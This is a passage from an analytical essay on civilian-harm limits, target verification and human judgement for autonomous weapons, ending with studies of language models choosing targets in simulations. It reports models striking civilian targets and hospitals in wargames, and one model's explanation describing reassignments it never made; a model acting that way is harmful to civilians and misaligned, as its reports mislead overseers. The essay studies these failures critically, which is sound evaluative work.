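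The estimate leaves out secondary explosions, weapon malfunctions and people who pass through unnoticed. A result of zero therefore means only that no casualties are expected under the method's assumptions, and people could still be in danger.

The last step is to ask whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander should decide. Dorsey explains that if projected civilian deaths fall below a set number, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a commander may be able to authorise the strike without higher approval or further steps to ensure its legality. American allies have used such values in coalition operations, and Israel has reportedly followed a similar practice in Gaza.

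The cut-off determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. If the cut-off is five expected deaths, a local commander has the authority to approve a strike expected to kill four people in order to destroy a single empty lorry, even though that strike could be unlawful. A strike expected to kill eight might be lawful if it would stop a major attack, but a higher commander would have to decide.

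If developers put the same figure into an autonomous weapon, there may be no higher commander to consult during the mission, so the cut-off becomes a cap on harm. The weapon holds fire when expected harm exceeds the cap, which may be stricter than the original policy. When expected harm is below the cap, the weapon may attack without the assessment of military advantage that a human commander was still supposed to make. The figure was safe to use only with that assessment.

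### How far experts agree

One way to judge a computation would be to compare its results with human experts' judgments. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how well experts agree with each other. Their participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who worked on the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public.

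Each participant read about two possible attacks in a war between invented countries. One target was the enemy's main headquarters, which had considerable strategic value. The other was a fairly small airbase, one of the enemy's three. Both were near densely populated areas, and the descriptions ruled out any less harmful way of gaining the same advantage. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that the attack was allowed only if it endangered no civilians, allowed despite almost any harm to civilians, or allowed if it endangered no more than a number of civilians they named. They could also decline to give a reasoned answer.

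The experts chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did. They also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the rule implies, which the public did not reliably do. But those who named a number disagreed widely. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) gives the number of answers, the medians and the averages. The range of the middle half is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

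| Group and target | Answers with a number | Median permitted deaths | Range of the middle half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics, headquarters | 66 | 125 | 450 | 2,027 |
| Officers, headquarters | 99 | 50 | 183 | 11,448 |
| Public, headquarters | 196 | 47.5 | 90 | 53,393 |
| Academics, airbase | 69 | 50 | 85 | 527 |
| Officers, airbase | 99 | 50 | 80 | 30,888 |
| Public, airbase | 160 | 40 | 88 | 90,259 |

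For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would have allowed no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter at least 500. Some specialists would therefore consider an attack expected to kill 100 people clearly unlawful, while others would consider it well within the limit.

Profession explained little of this variation. Lawyers differed little from philosophers, and officers with combat experience differed little from those without it. Nationality mattered more. American academics and officers allowed more deaths than their counterparts from other countries and agreed less among themselves. But none of these national groups reached what the researchers considered reasonable agreement on both targets.

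Participants had to imagine how much the attack would help to win the war and then decide how many deaths that would justify, so their answers probably reflect disagreement about both. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a lawyer who comments on the results in the 2019 report, attributes part of the spread to different estimates of the advantage. The scenarios also gave participants far less information than a targeting staff would have. Most of the academics never named a number, so the figures for academics describe only the minority who were willing to give one.

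An earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, summarised in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, suggests that better information would not remove the problem. The participants assessed plans for targeted killings and approved more of them when the goal was more important and the infringement of rights less severe. These facts affected political "hawks", centrists and "doves" in much the same way, but hawks judged a plan proportionate 90.9 per cent of the time, centrists 78.1 per cent and doves 52.1 per cent.

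These results make human judgement a weak benchmark for the middle range of cases. The same software could pass when tested against one panel of experts and fail against another, without either panel making an obvious mistake. Training on the experts' answers would not solve the problem. A standard regression method predicts the average, which for the officers' answers about the headquarters was 11,448 permitted deaths because a few answers were enormous. The median was 50. The annotators in the COINE model would score outcomes rather than name casualty limits, but similar disagreements could affect their scores.

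Human judgement remains more useful in extreme cases. Responding to their own findings, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman suggest that experts can identify cases where the harm is plainly excessive, and that the drafters of the treaty may have had only such cases in mind. Testers could therefore require software to refuse attacks that nearly every expert rejects, and check whether it allows less harm for less valuable targets and ignores irrelevant details.

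Others draw a more radical conclusion. Amichai Cohen, another lawyer who comments in the 2019 report, argues that the rule protects civilians mainly through duties of care, such as gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, warning people and investigating afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, expresses doubt that experts can offer practical guidance on the number of deaths and proposes viewing the rule through virtue ethics, which concerns the character of the person who acts. Both approaches give an investigator something to examine besides a number, but they don't specify what a machine should do if four people are still beside the truck after all the precautions have been taken.

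Kremnitzer instead tries to clarify the judgment by suggesting that military advantage be expressed in lives saved where possible, so that both sides of the comparison have the same unit. He also proposes that commanders test their consistency by asking how many deaths among their own civilians they would accept from a similar enemy attack. Converting advantage into lives would require a forecast of how the attack affects the war. That forecast may be very uncertain, but a reviewer could challenge it.

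### The dispute over quantification

Some critics argue that a numerical output differs in kind from a legal assessment, so better data would not help. A commander assesses one attack in its circumstances and must be able to give reasons. A machine-learning system trained on past assessments would instead calculate how closely the attack resembles earlier ones that people called proportionate. An output of "85 per cent likely to be proportionate" would be a prediction about other people's verdicts, and might depend on legally irrelevant features.

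Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system could learn proportionality from precise labels when the law is vague by design. Jensen nevertheless concludes that Article 57 does not require human judgement. In his view, the law prescribes an analysis that a machine may perform if it can do so adequately, and states must not field a system that cannot.

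That answers the claim that the law reserves the analysis for humans, but it leaves open what "adequately" means. Jensen writes that a weapon choosing between objectives under Article 57(3) would have to make correct decisions, and that weapons reviews should assess whether it does. The spread of expert answers suggests that reviewers could recognise a correct decision in clear cases but would struggle in many others.

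The objection is strongest against software that predicts verdicts. It is weaker against a calculation whose inputs and threshold are stated, because a lawyer can reject the threshold or point to a missing consideration. Such a calculation can record some of the commander's reasons, including the harm expected and the limit applied, without replacing them.

An autonomous weapon that may encounter civilians needs a rule for when to hold fire, and any such rule implies a trade-off between harm and advantage. If nobody writes the trade-off down, it is still in the software's weights or training data, where a lawyer is much less likely to find it. A military can avoid the problem by using the weapon only where it expects no civilians. Kwik and colleagues note that there is then no expected civilian harm to compare in the tests for proportionality and minimisation.

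Dorsey objects that cut-off values turn civilian harm into "numerical tolerances" and replace case-by-case judgement with a fixed benchmark. Commanders may then approve whatever falls below it, in effect treating the permitted deaths as a quota. They may also anchor on the first estimate they see and adjust too little when new information arrives. Over time, they could lose the skill of making the assessment themselves.

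The experiment offers mixed evidence on anchoring. Before giving their own limits, some participants learned that the attack would kill about 30 civilians. The 2019 report finds that this figure influenced the academics and the public, but finds no such effect among the officers. Van Aaken's *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* similarly reports that framing had little effect on judges, although those judges were assessing constitutional cases. Professional experience may therefore reduce these effects, but neither result shows how officers would behave after months of approving strikes using the same cut-off.

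The case for explicit numbers is that unassisted judgement is also unreliable, and harder to review. Without a common limit, one commander might accept 50 civilian deaths in an attack on a headquarters and another might accept 500. If the limit is published or recorded internally, a lawyer can ask who set it, compare it with the value of the targets and demand a lower one. If a military raises it from five to fifteen, there is a record of the change, which there might not be for a general shift in attitudes.

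Applying a limit consistently also carries a risk, because a bad limit then affects every attack that uses it. Dorsey is right that automation can spread such an error faster than individual commanders would. Her concern also applies to how organisations use a number, since being able to see a limit helps an official little if they never reconsider it. A limit is more defensible as a ceiling that stops an attack or sends it to a person for review. For an attack below the ceiling, someone would still need to judge whether the particular target justified the expected harm, and the record would need to include that person's reasons as well as the number.

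## What commanders approve at launch and what they expect to happen

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge whether the harm is justified before anyone knows which targets the system will find. In the radar and truck example, the system has two munitions and five encounters, each with a 0.2 chance of being a radar. It attacks any radar it meets while it has a munition, and uses any remaining munitions on trucks at the end. Suppose each attack on a truck is expected to cause three civilian casualties, each attack on a radar is expected to cause none, and the harm penalty is too low to prevent either kind of attack.

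| Radars among the five encounters | Chance | Targets attacked | Expected civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | Two trucks | 6 |
| One | 41% | One radar and one truck | 3 |
| Two or more | 26% | Two radars | 0 |

The average is about 3.2, but the commander is approving the possibility of all three outcomes in the table. A commander who pictures two destroyed radars and no civilian harm has the least likely outcome in mind.

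### The four parts of verifying a target

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the Article 57 duty to verify targets into four parts. For a suspected supply truck, the attacker first gathers information about the vehicle and its surroundings, then assesses how reliable that information is, since it may be out of date or planted by the enemy. The attacker also decides whether such a vehicle is a military objective (legal characterisation) and confirms that the vehicle about to be hit is the one these findings are about (individuation).

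Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular object, not its category. Agreeing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have read the law in a similar way. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal looked at who was targeted in specific incidents rather than judging attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. NATO doctrine likewise requires the crew to positively identify a target just before the attack, even if headquarters staff approved it weeks earlier.

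When a commander activates a weapon that will find its own targets, there is no particular object to identify yet, so Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to identify the target at activation. The same applies to proportionality, minimising harm and choosing the less dangerous of two similar targets, because each depends on where the actual target is and what surrounds it.

The treaty does not specify how certain the attacker must be, and the national standards Sari collects differ. The British manual gives a person or object the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial", Norway's requires a lawful target to be more likely than not, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. A well-founded 60 per cent confidence would meet the Norwegian standard but probably not the French. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the required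 certainty depends on both the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. That view gives some support to designing software to accept more doubt about valuable targets, but only if the software also accounts for who would die if the label were wrong.

### What the machine does in two configurations

Sari describes two configurations, based on real weapons, to show how people and machines can share the duty. One is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a set area, detects radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals. It dives on a match and aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People complete the legal characterisation before launch by deciding that such radars are lawful targets, building the library and setting how certain a match must be. The munition gathers some of the information, checks how well the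 signal matches and picks out the individual radar. Its share is modest because the emission it detects also defines the target category.

The other configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided munition that recognises targets in camera images. Normally, an operator assigns it a particular target. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for two categories, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled artillery, then ranks what it finds and distributes its attacks. People still choose the categories and the ranking criteria, but the software relies on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and it must track the chosen vehicle until impact. If it could also adjust its own target profiles, it would start to change the category that people had approved.

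The Harpy configuration nearly solves the problem of verification but does almost nothing to address proportionality. A hostile radar on a school roof emits the same signal as one in a field, so a commander could have every reason to trust the identification and still know nothing about the people beside the target.

### Approving a class of targets, an area and a time

The opposing view is that people can make the necessary judgements at launch if they set narrow enough limits. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes later, people must assess every possible strike at activation, across the whole area and period of operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC therefore wants limits on target types, duration and area. A commander can plausibly assess every strike a system might make on warships in an otherwise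 empty stretch of sea over the next 20 minutes, but not every strike on trucks in a province over six hours.

Other lawyers accept advance approval on different terms. Sari cites Marco Sassòli, who argues that planners may be far from an attack in time and distance if they define the parameters and make sure the system has the information it needs to apply them. Daniele Amoroso is stricter and would accept a proportionality calculation made during planning only for systems that cannot loiter and are carrying out deliberate, planned missions.

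Sari's main objection is that the ICRC's positions are inconsistent. If verification requires a person to classify the particular object, and no person can do so at activation, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would therefore drop the claim that a machine may never carry out a legal assessment. The treaty places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on an attack, but it does not prescribe the instruments they use. A system that holds fire below a set confidence level implements the rule on doubt, provided a reasonable commander would accept that level.

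The ICRC could reply that verification is a duty of conduct, a point Sari also makes. The duty requires what is feasible and does not guarantee a correct result. A commander who has watched an empty stretch of sea, limited the mission to 20 minutes and chosen a well-tested system may have done everything feasible before launch, even though no particular ship was in view. This reply works only if using the weapon was itself a reasonable choice. If a crewed aircraft could have identified the ship more reliably with little military disadvantage, doing everything feasible would have meant sending the aircraft. Sari accepts this too, and says that people must take part where they can feasibly verify targets with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal.

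In practice, the two sides differ most about what a user must arrange for the time after launch. Sari sees three options. The system can send sensor data back to a person who makes the remaining judgements, which slows the attack. It can make those judgements itself, although nearly everyone agrees that current software cannot handle proportionality. Or it can disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which avoids the proportionality judgement but severely limits the system's military use, particularly since civilian property is harder to avoid than civilians. On either view, an investigator would look at the choices people made before launch, but on Sari's view the investigator must also ask how the people responsible provided for the judgements they could not yet make.

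### One engagement or the whole mission

Sari and the ICRC disagree about when someone must assess an engagement, but both treat each engagement as a separate attack. Writers whom Sari cites also disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous system begins when a person activates the system, when the system identifies a possible target or when it selects one.

Assessing each engagement separately prevents one valuable target from being used to justify several wasteful attacks, as the headquarters was in the earlier example. Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I similarly prohibits bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. The weakness of separate assessment is that nobody has to consider the combined effects of the engagements.

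Suppose a system carries six munitions and has a harm cap of 3 expected casualties per engagement. The commander expects it to find a convoy of two trucks on an open road, with about 0.5 expected casualties per truck. Instead, the system finds that the convoy has six trucks and has stopped in a village.

| Truck | Expected casualties | Running total with the cap alone | Running total with a mission limit of 6 |
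|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5, holds |
| 4 | 1.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 6, holds |
| 6 | 2.5 | 14 | 6, holds |

Every engagement stays within the casualty cap, but the total is 14 casualties, 14 times what the commander expected. Nobody approved that total: one person set a cap of three casualties per attack, another loaded six munitions, and the commander had two trucks in mind. The cap and the number of munitions allowed up to 18 casualties.

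A mission limit would have stopped most of the harm, but it makes permitted casualties a scarce resource, like munitions. If a radar had appeared after the fourth truck, with one expected casualty, the system could not have attacked it, because the attacks on trucks had used up the limit. The limit also would not make the permitted attacks lawful, since three casualties may be excessive for one truck whatever the total. A commander who wants to know the worst case needs both a limit on casualties per attack and a limit on the mission total.

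Small risks of misidentification add up in the same way. If each engagement has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and the errors are independent, ten engagements have about a 40 per cent chance of hitting at least one. A commander who approves a 5 per cent risk for each engagement may not realise how high the risk is for the whole mission.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It dates from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the current version from January 2023. Its best-known rule is that weapons must be designed to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the level can differ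 between weapons and situations. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so the rule does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

The directive also requires testing and training to ensure that a system completes its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If the system cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. According to the Department of Defense's summary, people who authorise or operate the weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

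These rules might not have caught the attack in the village. The system stayed in its area, finished on time and attacked only trucks, the type of target the commander intended. Whether 14 expected casualties were "unacceptable" depends on a limit that nobody had set for the mission. A system's behaviour is much easier to check against its operators' intentions if someone has written down the expected number and mix of engagements as well as the boundaries.

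The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The new version is to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and results and correct them. The memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force. Because the policy is changing, an auditor should establish which version of the directive applied when officials approved a particular system.

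Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week later about the risks of a rapid revision, including any changes that would curtail human judgement or shorten testing. Senator Gallego's office (2026) listed several questions, including how the update would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops. Meanwhile, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. But according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the text does not detail what that judgement would involve. Enacting the phrase would make it harder for a later administration to drop, but would not specify what a commander should do before launch.

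### Human involvement that varies with the mission

Deveraux (2026) tries to fill that gap in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph. He argues that the directive explains how to get a weapon approved for development but offers little guidance on using it. He thinks the debate pays too much attention to what an operator can do after activation. In his view, humans are always in control of these weapons because they design them, assign their missions, and decide when and where to use them.

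Deveraux proposes four pillars: certification of the people who plan and launch missions, authority to launch, restrictions on use, and accountability when a mission goes wrong. A certified staff that completes a lawful planning process would satisfy the requirement for human judgement. He favours few blanket restrictions and would have planners work through a checklist for each operation. The extent of human involvement would depend on whether the mission is to hunt critical targets, stop incoming missiles or deny terrain to an enemy. Missile defence leaves very little time for a person to intervene, and he treats it as teamwork between humans and machines.

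Varying human involvement in this way makes sense, and the checklist would be a good place to record the total harm a commander is prepared to accept. The claim that humans are always in control is less convincing. It establishes who is responsible, but people can design a system, choose its mission and still be wrong about what it will do, as the commander in the village example was after making every decision that Deveraux lists. Deveraux's accountability proposals suit that problem better, but mandatory investigations of unintended engagements, and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one used for aviation safety, would respond only to harm that had already happened.

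### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the first error arose when Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered the many types of such missile in use around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their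 training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A person authorised that engagement, so it was not autonomous in the sense used here. It is still relevant because the decisive error was in a target class that people had approved in advance. The approval was reasonable in the abstract, since a missile attacking the battery was plainly a lawful target. But the stored description of the missile also fitted a friendly aircraft, and the person at the console did little more than confirm the match.

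A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If a system mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Crews who expected mainly missiles underestimated the chance that an alarm was false.

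### Over-reliance and the idea of command

Experiments on automation suggest that such trust is common and hard to correct. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, those students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one.

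Consistent performance can make people less likely to notice an automated system's failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked participants to supervise an automated engine monitor while doing other tasks. Participants noticed 82 per cent of the monitor's failures when its reliability varied, but 33 per cent when it stayed constant. A long series of successful trials might therefore leave a commander less prepared for a mission that goes wrong.

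A short familiarisation course may not help commanders either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with more. A short course could move commanders from the first group into the second.

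These experiments tested people who watched a machine or received its advice. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon must instead predict what it will do and accept the consequences. There is less research on that task. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that militaries should command such machines instead of trying to control them closely, much as an officer gives a subordinate a purpose and some limits and leaves the method open. Close control depends on a communication link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive.

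The comparison with a human subordinate has a limit that the paper partly acknowledges. Mission command, as armies call this approach, relies on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation. In a table of which mission command principles suit machines, the paper marks mutual trust as no, and both understanding and the commander's intent as "yes and no". A lieutenant told to stop a convoy would probably realise that the order did not anticipate a crowded village, and might call back, whereas a decision rule would compare six harm estimates with a cap and proceed. The less a machine can infer from an order, the more its commander needs to know about how it works, but mission command is meant to spare commanders that detail. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their concept with an imagined scenario, so it has yet to be shown that commanders could predict a machine's behaviour from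 the intent they gave it.

### Measuring the expectation gap

The expectation gap is the difference between the engagements an operator predicts and those that occur. A military could measure it before using a weapon by asking the people who would authorise a mission to write down their predictions, then running the system's actual software in simulation.

Testers should check which targets an operator predicted, as well as how many. In the first of the two missions compared earlier, the system met a truck, a radar and then three more trucks. An operator who knew only the priority list and the two munitions might predict attacks on the first truck and the radar. The system attacked the radar and the last truck, so the operator would have predicted the right number of engagements but got one of the two targets wrong. That error is serious if the first truck was on an empty road and the last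 was beside a market. Testers should therefore record unpredicted engagements separately from predicted ones that never happened, because the former can cause unforeseen harm and the latter mainly reduce the mission's military value.

Even an operator who understands the system perfectly cannot know what it will meet, so predictions should be probabilities. Suppose an operator gives a 10 per cent chance that the system will attack a truck near houses, and it does so in 40 per cent of the simulated missions. The gap is 30 percentage points. A standard way to score such forecasts, the Brier score, takes the average of:

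(predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the attack occurs and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. The operator's score is 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.33. A forecast of exactly 40 per cent would score 0.24, which is the part due to chance. The remaining 0.09 is due to the operator's error and equals the square of the 30-point gap.

A second round of predictions can help show why operators predict badly. Operators would first predict from the normal briefing alone, then again after also seeing a list of the objects the system would encounter and how it would classify them. Operators who do badly at first but well with the list understand the decision rule but misjudge the area, so better intelligence or a shorter mission might help. Those who still do badly with the list do not understand the rule. They need training or a simpler rule, such as a fixed threshold, even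 if the simpler rule reduces military value.

Testers should also ask operators about the total expected civilian casualties in a mission. An operator might name a total that only one mission in twenty should exceed. If 200 of 1,000 simulated missions exceed it, rather than about 50, the operator would be approving launches while underestimating the risk of high casualties.

The measurement is reliable only if the simulation is realistic. A Patriot trial with many incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft could have produced a small gap without revealing the danger. Testers would need to include unlikely surroundings and faulty sensors, and to repeat the exercise when the software changes. A small gap also does not make a weapon lawful, since a system that attacks everything it encounters is very easy to predict.

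The simulation results would still matter in a legal inquiry, because proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect. If a commander had seen simulations in which one mission in three led to six expected casualties, it would be hard to argue afterwards that such a mission was unforeseeable. If nobody had run the simulations, an investigator could ask whether running them would have been a feasible precaution.

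## Experiments with language models choosing targets and assigning defenders

The decision rules described so far turn a commander's priorities into numbers before the mission starts. Some researchers instead describe the priorities in words to a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, and let it choose targets or assign weapons. The public tests of this idea are simulations. In most of them, the model acts as a planner or adviser, which would make it a decision-support system, but a model could also serve as the decision rule of an autonomous weapon.

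### Replacing weights with written instructions

Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, applied the idea to weapon-target assignment in air defence. In the classical approach they describe, software gives each pairing of an interceptor and a target a cost, then picks the plan with the lowest total:

cost = w1 × distance + w2 × relative speed + w3 × threat level + w4 × mission relevance

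Instead of using the four weights, which someone has to choose, Autenrieb and Ostermann gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the distances, speeds and threat levels, the priorities of the defended sites, and written preferences. These were to favour targets that were close or about to strike, protect high-priority sites, and make few changes to earlier assignments. The instructions did not include a rule for how much closer a target had to be to outweigh a higher priority, so the model had to make that trade-off.

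Unlike a harm penalty, an instruction such as "radars first, and keep civilian harm low" contains no figure that a lawyer could challenge. An auditor could estimate the trade-off by varying the targets and noting when the model's choice changes, but would have to repeat the test whenever someone changed the wording or updated the model.

Autenrieb and Ostermann report one scenario, in which ten interceptors faced ten targets that were heading for three sites and took no evasive action. The interceptors stopped every target. The paper says classical methods performed similarly but gives no figures, and it leaves thorough benchmarking to later work.

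The result shows almost nothing about priorities, because there were enough interceptors for every target. If each interceptor takes a different target, the threat and relevance terms in the classical formula add the same total to every plan, so they cannot affect the choice. A test with ten targets and six interceptors would have forced the model to leave something undefended.

It is also hard to tell how much the model contributed. A classical solver produced the first assignment, the instructions favoured keeping earlier assignments, and a classical solver would take over after repeated errors. The paper does not report how often this happened.

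An illustrative response in the paper repeats the previous assignment exactly, but its explanation describes a reassignment of two interceptors. If the engagement record kept only the explanation, auditors would be misled about what the system did.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) objects more broadly that when language-model agents combine battlefield data and perform command functions, the agents rather than humans process the commander's intentions and the data. A commander who reasons only from what an agent has selected is like a prosecutor who charges a suspect because a police officer left out the alibi. Conventional software also filters information, but its developers can usually inspect the filter, which is much harder with a language model.

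### Targets chosen in simulated crises

Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, tested which targets language models select when they can choose freely. Each simulation had six invented nations, all run by the same model, and began with one nation's surprise attack on another. In each of 14 turns, a nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these actions were strikes, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilian and military purposes, and attacking one can be lawful.

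Drinkall ran 90 simulations, ten with each model (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1) in each setting (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East). Two of the four metrics count civilian and dual-use strikes per simulation. The other two use a casualty value that Drinkall assigned to each type of civilian or dual-use target. One averages this value over all strikes on such targets, and the other averages the highest value from each simulation.

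| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | Average casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to strike a civilian target at least once. Its average casualty value over a whole simulation was 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini-2.5, and it scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on both casualty metrics. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets. Region made little difference to civilian strikes, although two models struck more dual-use targets in some regions than in the South China Sea.

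The percentages in the first column cover all six nations over the whole crisis. Together, the nations could take up to 252 actions besides messages, so even LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes were less than 1.5 per cent of the possible total. However small their share, the rule of distinction prohibits every deliberate attack on a hospital. The strikes were also concentrated in a few simulations. Gemini-2.5 made 27 civilian strikes, all in five of its 30 simulations, so a tester who ran it three or four times might well have seen none.

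Strikes on civilian targets became more common as the crises went on. At least one nation made such a strike in 2.5 per cent of turns 1 to 4 and 25.3 per cent of turns 10 to 14. The average casualty value across all three models rose from 16.5 to 27.7 over the same period. This may be because each new prompt included the history of earlier attacks, making further attacks seem normal or justified as retaliation, but the study did not test this.

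### What the casualty values measure

Drinkall describes the casualty values as a measure of how much civilian harm a model tolerates. However, the prompts did not include these values or any legal limits. They contained only short descriptions. One, for example, described a strike on a refugee camp and mentioned extensive civilian harm. The values resemble the casualty estimates that the United States military compares with a cut-off, but the prompts gave the models no cut-off.

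Each type of target has a fixed value, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, so the average can rise only if the mix of targets changes. If the models had chosen evenly within each group, a rise from 16.5 to 27.7 would mean that the civilian share of these strikes grew from about 2 to about 11 per cent. That change is serious, but it does not show that a model would choose to destroy a particular military target if doing so would kill 28 people.

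The values are also rough. Drinkall took the three deadliest suitable events for each type of target from a conflict database covering 2015 to 2024 and averaged the deaths. For hospitals, the three events had 471, 100 and 60 deaths, so the average is 210, while the median is 100. One event with ten deaths counts as a strike on both a port and a telecoms hub. The value for a refugee camp is 86 in the main text but 64 in the appendix.

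Drinkall says that the casualty values are synthetic and suitable only for comparing models. He also notes that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, that more runs would help, and that there was no human baseline. The finding that all three models sometimes chose civilian targets is more secure, because it does not depend on the casualty values.

### Newer models and legal compliance

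The three models Drinkall tested are now old. The closest later test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used different scenarios and measures, so it is not a replication. It gave nine models, most of them newer than Drinkall's, 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model acted as a tactical commander and wrote a plan. Three of the nine models then judged whether each plan, including their own, complied with the legal constraints in the scenario, such as the presence of a protected site.

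The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied 92.0 per cent of the time, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0 per cent. Three large open-weight models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent, and three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status, while the strongest models made subtler mistakes, for example about proportionality.

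Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent. The figure for disproportionate force is the least certain, because experts disagree about how many deaths an attack can justify. Their answers varied enormously when Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked them. Three experts in military law wrote the checklists for judging the plans, and a different panel might have classified some of the same plans as lawful.

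The results for small models matter most for a weapon that must carry its own model because it has to work without a network connection. Developers often compress such models by storing their internal numbers with less precision. Compression reduced the compliance of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, so test results for the full version of a model may not hold for the compressed one.

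Li and colleagues also removed parts of the scenarios. The best model's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40 per cent of the information missing, and to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. The models tended to rely on whatever simple measures remained, such as troop numbers, and rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. A model instructed to put civilian protection first could therefore still fail to account for nearby civilians if the report that mentioned them never arrived.

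### Rules with priority levels and a second model as a check

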